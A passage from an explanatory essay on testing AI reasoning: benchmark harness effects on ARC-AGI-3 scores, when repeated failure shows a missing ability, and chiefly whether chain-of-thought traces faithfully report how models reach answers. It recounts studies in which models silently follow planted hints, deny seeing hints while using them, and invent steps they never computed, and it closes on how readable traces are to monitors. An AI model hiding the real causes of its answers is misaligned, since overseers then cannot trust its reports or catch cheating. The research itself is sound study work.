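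OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old record instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an even larger gain.

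The percentages also depend on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether it finishes, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it was unable to solve 37% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is suitable for comparing models. The Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general human-level intelligence should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

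The Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players could remember what they had just been thinking. The Adapter doesn't give the model the rules of the games, so a score of 99.9% is strong evidence that Astra can work out rules of this kind. The 62.7% score also depends on how well Astra can write notes and resume a game from them. That ability matters to people who use the model in software that discards its reasoning.

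But the harness doesn't explain every low score. TNW notes that reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so a fair comparison still shows a large difference. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games.

### When should repeated failure count?

If defenders of a model can always blame the prompt, the harness or the time limit, no test can show that it lacks an ability. Firestone accepts that some failures do show a missing ability, and gives an example from research on animals. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases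 but never its grammar, which is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees cannot learn a human language.

His example from machines is a study of nine image-recognition networks. The networks easily learned to judge whether two simple shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed only six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The networks' success on the other problems makes it unlikely that they failed because of the pictures or because they had to choose between two answers.

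An excuse for a model's failure is a claim about what caused it, so researchers can test it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Models did worse on these when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and some took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly. Researchers could test this reply by numbering the letters for the model so that it didn't have to count. If it still failed, trouble with counting probably wouldn't explain the failure.

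Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly, readily doubting that a model's success reflects a real ability but seldom doubting that its failure reflects the lack of one. They call a related bias "mechanistic chauvinism": dismissing a success because the model reached it differently from people. A model that has memorized a huge table of sums can't add, but one that uses a general method can, even if no person would add that way.

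Some researchers recommend looking inside models as well as testing their behavior. In one case, a small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered with its results. Its score alone would not have revealed the method. However, a method found inside a network may contribute little to what the network does, so this evidence needs checking too.

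Nim and the image networks suggest a rule for when to stop making excuses. Repeated failure is good evidence that a system lacks a capacity if:

1. every problem has a solution, and the scoring accepts all correct answers;
2. the system succeeds on a control task that makes the same demands but doesn't require the capacity;
3. it keeps failing when testers change the wording, the answer format, the examples, the time and the memory available;
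4. the testers decided in advance which conditions would count as suitable.

The last condition prevents either side from changing the standard after seeing the results. The problems about catering trays are a good model for the control task, since one version revealed the hidden fee and the other did not.

Suppose a model that has a reasoning ability still fails 60% of tests of that ability because of their format, while a model without it fails 95%. One failure lowers a 50% probability that the model has the ability to 39%. If the model fails four tests with unrelated formats, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.95)⁴, or about 0.16, and the probability falls to 14%. But if all four tests use the same confusing format, they provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should stay close to 39%.

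Even a sound conclusion like this applies only to the system tested. The nine networks processed images in one direction, from input to output, and the researchers suggested that a different design might succeed. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the games in July 2026 was a poor guide to how OpenAI's next flagship model would perform in September.

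## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many current language models write at length before they answer. Given the problem about the catering trays, a model might work out the discounted price, find the $3.00 left over, write "wait, the fee is per tray", and then give a total. Researchers call this intermediate text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because it reads like a transcript of someone thinking, readers are tempted to conclude that deliberation produced the answer, which is a new form of the listener's inference about the gardener.

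### What the training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that this process typically does not reward or penalize the content of the trace, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model earns the same reward for a trace full of mistakes as for a flawless one if both end in the right answer.

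Training favors written reasoning that helps the model answer correctly. It favors accurate accounts of how the model reached its answer only if accuracy also helps. A phrase such as "let me check" may also just imitate human text.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's answer. This is a separate question from whether writing the trace helps the model. A student's scribbles may help him solve a problem even if nobody could reconstruct his thinking from them. Another student could copy a neighbor's answer and then write a clear, valid derivation of it.

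### Traces that help without making sense

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced a small model's written reasoning with a row of dots. They gave it a list of numbers and asked whether any three of them had digits that summed to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that produced dots first was right every time, while a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing.

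Each dot gives the model another place to calculate, even though the dots contain no information about the problem. The model can add one pair of numbers at one dot and a different pair at the next, then combine the results at the end. It learned to do this only when half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. Dots had not helped GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 on ordinary questions, but they help newer models somewhat. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letters.

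Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from correct traces of a standard search method called A*, some from traces that made sense but belonged to a different maze, and some from solutions alone. Each trace listed the squares that A* had considered, in order, with their distances, so a program could check every step.

| Training examples | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
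|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10% | No traces |
| Solutions with correct traces | 80% | 98% |
| Solutions with traces from other mazes | 83% | 0% |

The swapped traces described searches of unrelated mazes, so the models trained on them can't have found their paths by following the steps they wrote. The traces may have worked like the dots, by letting the models do more computation.

The models that learned from correct traces mostly wrote valid ones, but on unfamiliar problems their correct answers were less likely to come with a valid trace. In a separate experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 52% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. Rewarding correct answers didn't fix this. For one group of models, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89%, while the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

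These models were small and trained only on mazes, and a chatbot trained on human text may use its traces differently. Still, the experiment undermines the common argument that if traces improve a model's answers, the steps in them must be the steps that produced those answers.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Nobody can check a chatbot's trace against A*, so researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause and looking for it in the trace:

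1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its trace mentions the professor's opinion.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that hints, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, systematically influenced answers without appearing in the traces. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts both studies, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

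These rates vary widely with the model and the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of their cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters and found rates between 40% and 90%. The rates also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 13 percentage points.

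How often a model acknowledges the hints that change its answers determines how much a reader can learn from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed the answer, and that the model never mentions hints that had no effect. If the model acknowledges influential hints 25% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers the probability that it changed the answer only to 43%. If the model acknowledges them 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%.

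Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the working, which could explain the gap without suppression. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

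### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count a trace as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. Too many things influence a model's calculations for any readable account to list them all. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. The trace would have helped cause the answer even though it didn't mention the professor.

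The researchers took traces from three small models that had failed the hint test and replaced each with an ellipsis. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and about 60% of the time in one, so those traces had some influence on the answers. The researchers also had the models write many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Writing more traces made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question.

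That 90% is limited reassurance because it depends on reading 16 traces. If each trace has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads only one trace would miss the professor's influence 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false. But without the hint the model would have chosen A, so a trace that omits it leaves out the most important reason the model chose B. Incompleteness also doesn't excuse a trace that denies there was a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hints in their answers.

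Reasoning traces can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether town A is south of town B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is south of A. Each trace could look sensible by itself, but the pair suggests that something other than geography influenced the answers.

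### Carrying the one

Some researchers look inside the model instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum roughly while another works out its last digit. For example, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95.

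When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, then carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a reader could not have told from the explanation that the model had used a different one.

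But the model wrote this explanation after it had answered. The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, which is slightly different from showing that a trace written before the answer is wrong. Other examples in the same research concern traces directly. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step corresponding to the square root of 64, as the trace implied. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backward and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

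The method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even for short prompts, so it could miss a calculation. But it found the square root calculation, which makes the absence of a cosine calculation more suspicious.

### Stockings and swinging cords

People also misreport the causes of their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

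In another of their studies, students memorized pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Pairs such as "ocean-moon" were meant to suggest Tide. Across eight such cues, the expected answers became twice as common. Most students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier that was much like a hint test. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them said that his hint had helped. Some people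 had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet all of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behavior by judging what a plausible cause would be, not by observing their own thinking. In one of their experiments, removing a passage from a story made no detectable difference to its emotional impact. Yet most students who had read the passage said it had added to the impact, and students who had read the story without it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Such reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

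They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't show that people can never report their thinking accurately, since most of the questions came after the thinking was over. For the same reason, Bassetti's participants could explain their answers to the Bier story without revealing how they had reached them.

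Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this pattern because it describes what anyone would expect someone to do when adding 36 and 59. A reasoning trace is more like the notes a person makes while working. The model writes it before the answer, and each word can influence what comes next, so the trace, unlike a shopper's explanation, can be part of the process that produces the answer. Maier's "less than a third" is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%, but the two figures measure different kinds of report.

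### "Wait" and "let me check"

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 highlighted what they called an "aha moment", when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem and seemed to have a sudden insight. Other researchers cited by Valmeekam and colleagues have credited behaviors such as checking and backtracking with making reasoning models more accurate. Valmeekam and colleagues compare readers who find meaning in "aha" or "let me think" to people looking at inkblots in a Rorschach test.

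The way these models learn gives some support to both views. If a model tends to catch its mistakes after writing "wait", training on correct answers will make the word more common. But the word will also remain if it does no harm, because training doesn't penalize it when the answer is right.

A researcher could test this by interrupting the model. Suppose a trace for the catering problem reaches $643.28, the price without the fees, and continues "Wait, I forgot the service fee." The researcher cuts the trace off just before "Wait" and makes the model answer immediately, repeating this many times. If the model nearly always answers $643.28 there but $648.78 after the sentence about the fee, the correction happened between those two points. If it already answers $648.78 before "Wait", it had made the correction before writing about it.

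The phrase "let me check" needs a different test, because a genuine check usually leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher could insert a mistake just before the phrase and compare how often the model corrects it with how often it corrects the same mistake in traces without the phrase. If the model corrected 60% of mistakes after "let me check" and 55% without it, the phrase would be very weak evidence of checking.

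*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticizes researchers who treat a longer trace as a sign of greater effort. In the maze study, when mazes were of the kind the models had trained on, the models wrote longer traces for those that took A* longer to search. On an unfamiliar kind, trace length had almost no relationship to difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted a hint's influence tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

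### When the steps have to be written down

There is more reason to trust a trace when a model can't solve the problem without writing something down. For example, a ball is under one of several cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, hundreds of times. To know where the ball is after each swap, you have to know where it was before. Beyond a certain length, models of the usual design can't solve this kind of multi-step problem if they must answer at once. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots don't remove this limit, because they let a model do more calculations side by side but not a long series in which each depends on the one before. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap can use each result in the next step.

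If a model reliably solves problems that require written intermediate steps, it must be doing some of the computation in its trace. It doesn't need the trace to answer a multiple-choice question with a hint, because copying a professor's answer takes no intermediate steps. Low scores on hint tests are therefore a poor guide to how models use their traces on long problems.

However, it is easy to misjudge which problems need the written steps. The models with swapped search traces solved 83% of the mazes without a single valid search, so the 10% solved by the models trained on solutions alone does not show that solving them requires a valid search. Models can also work through short chains of reasoning internally. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step representing Texas. Replacing it with California changed the answer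 from Austin to Sacramento.

Changing the trace gives more direct evidence than the difficulty of the problem does. In the catering problem, a researcher could change the fee in the trace from $0.50 to $0.70 per tray. A model that relies on that line should then answer $650.98. If it still answers $648.78, it either corrected the mistake or didn't use the line. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in roughly this way, by cutting traces short and adding mistakes. Young reports that the answers depended on the traces much more in some tasks than in others.

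A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. Someone watching for cheating, for instance, only needs traces that usually look different when a model cheats. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

New designs may also let models reason more without writing out the steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which can repeat internal calculations before producing the next word, as the experimental model did with the glow sticks. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. If models can complete longer chains of steps internally, a correct answer to a hard problem will be weaker evidence that the trace contains the steps that led to it.
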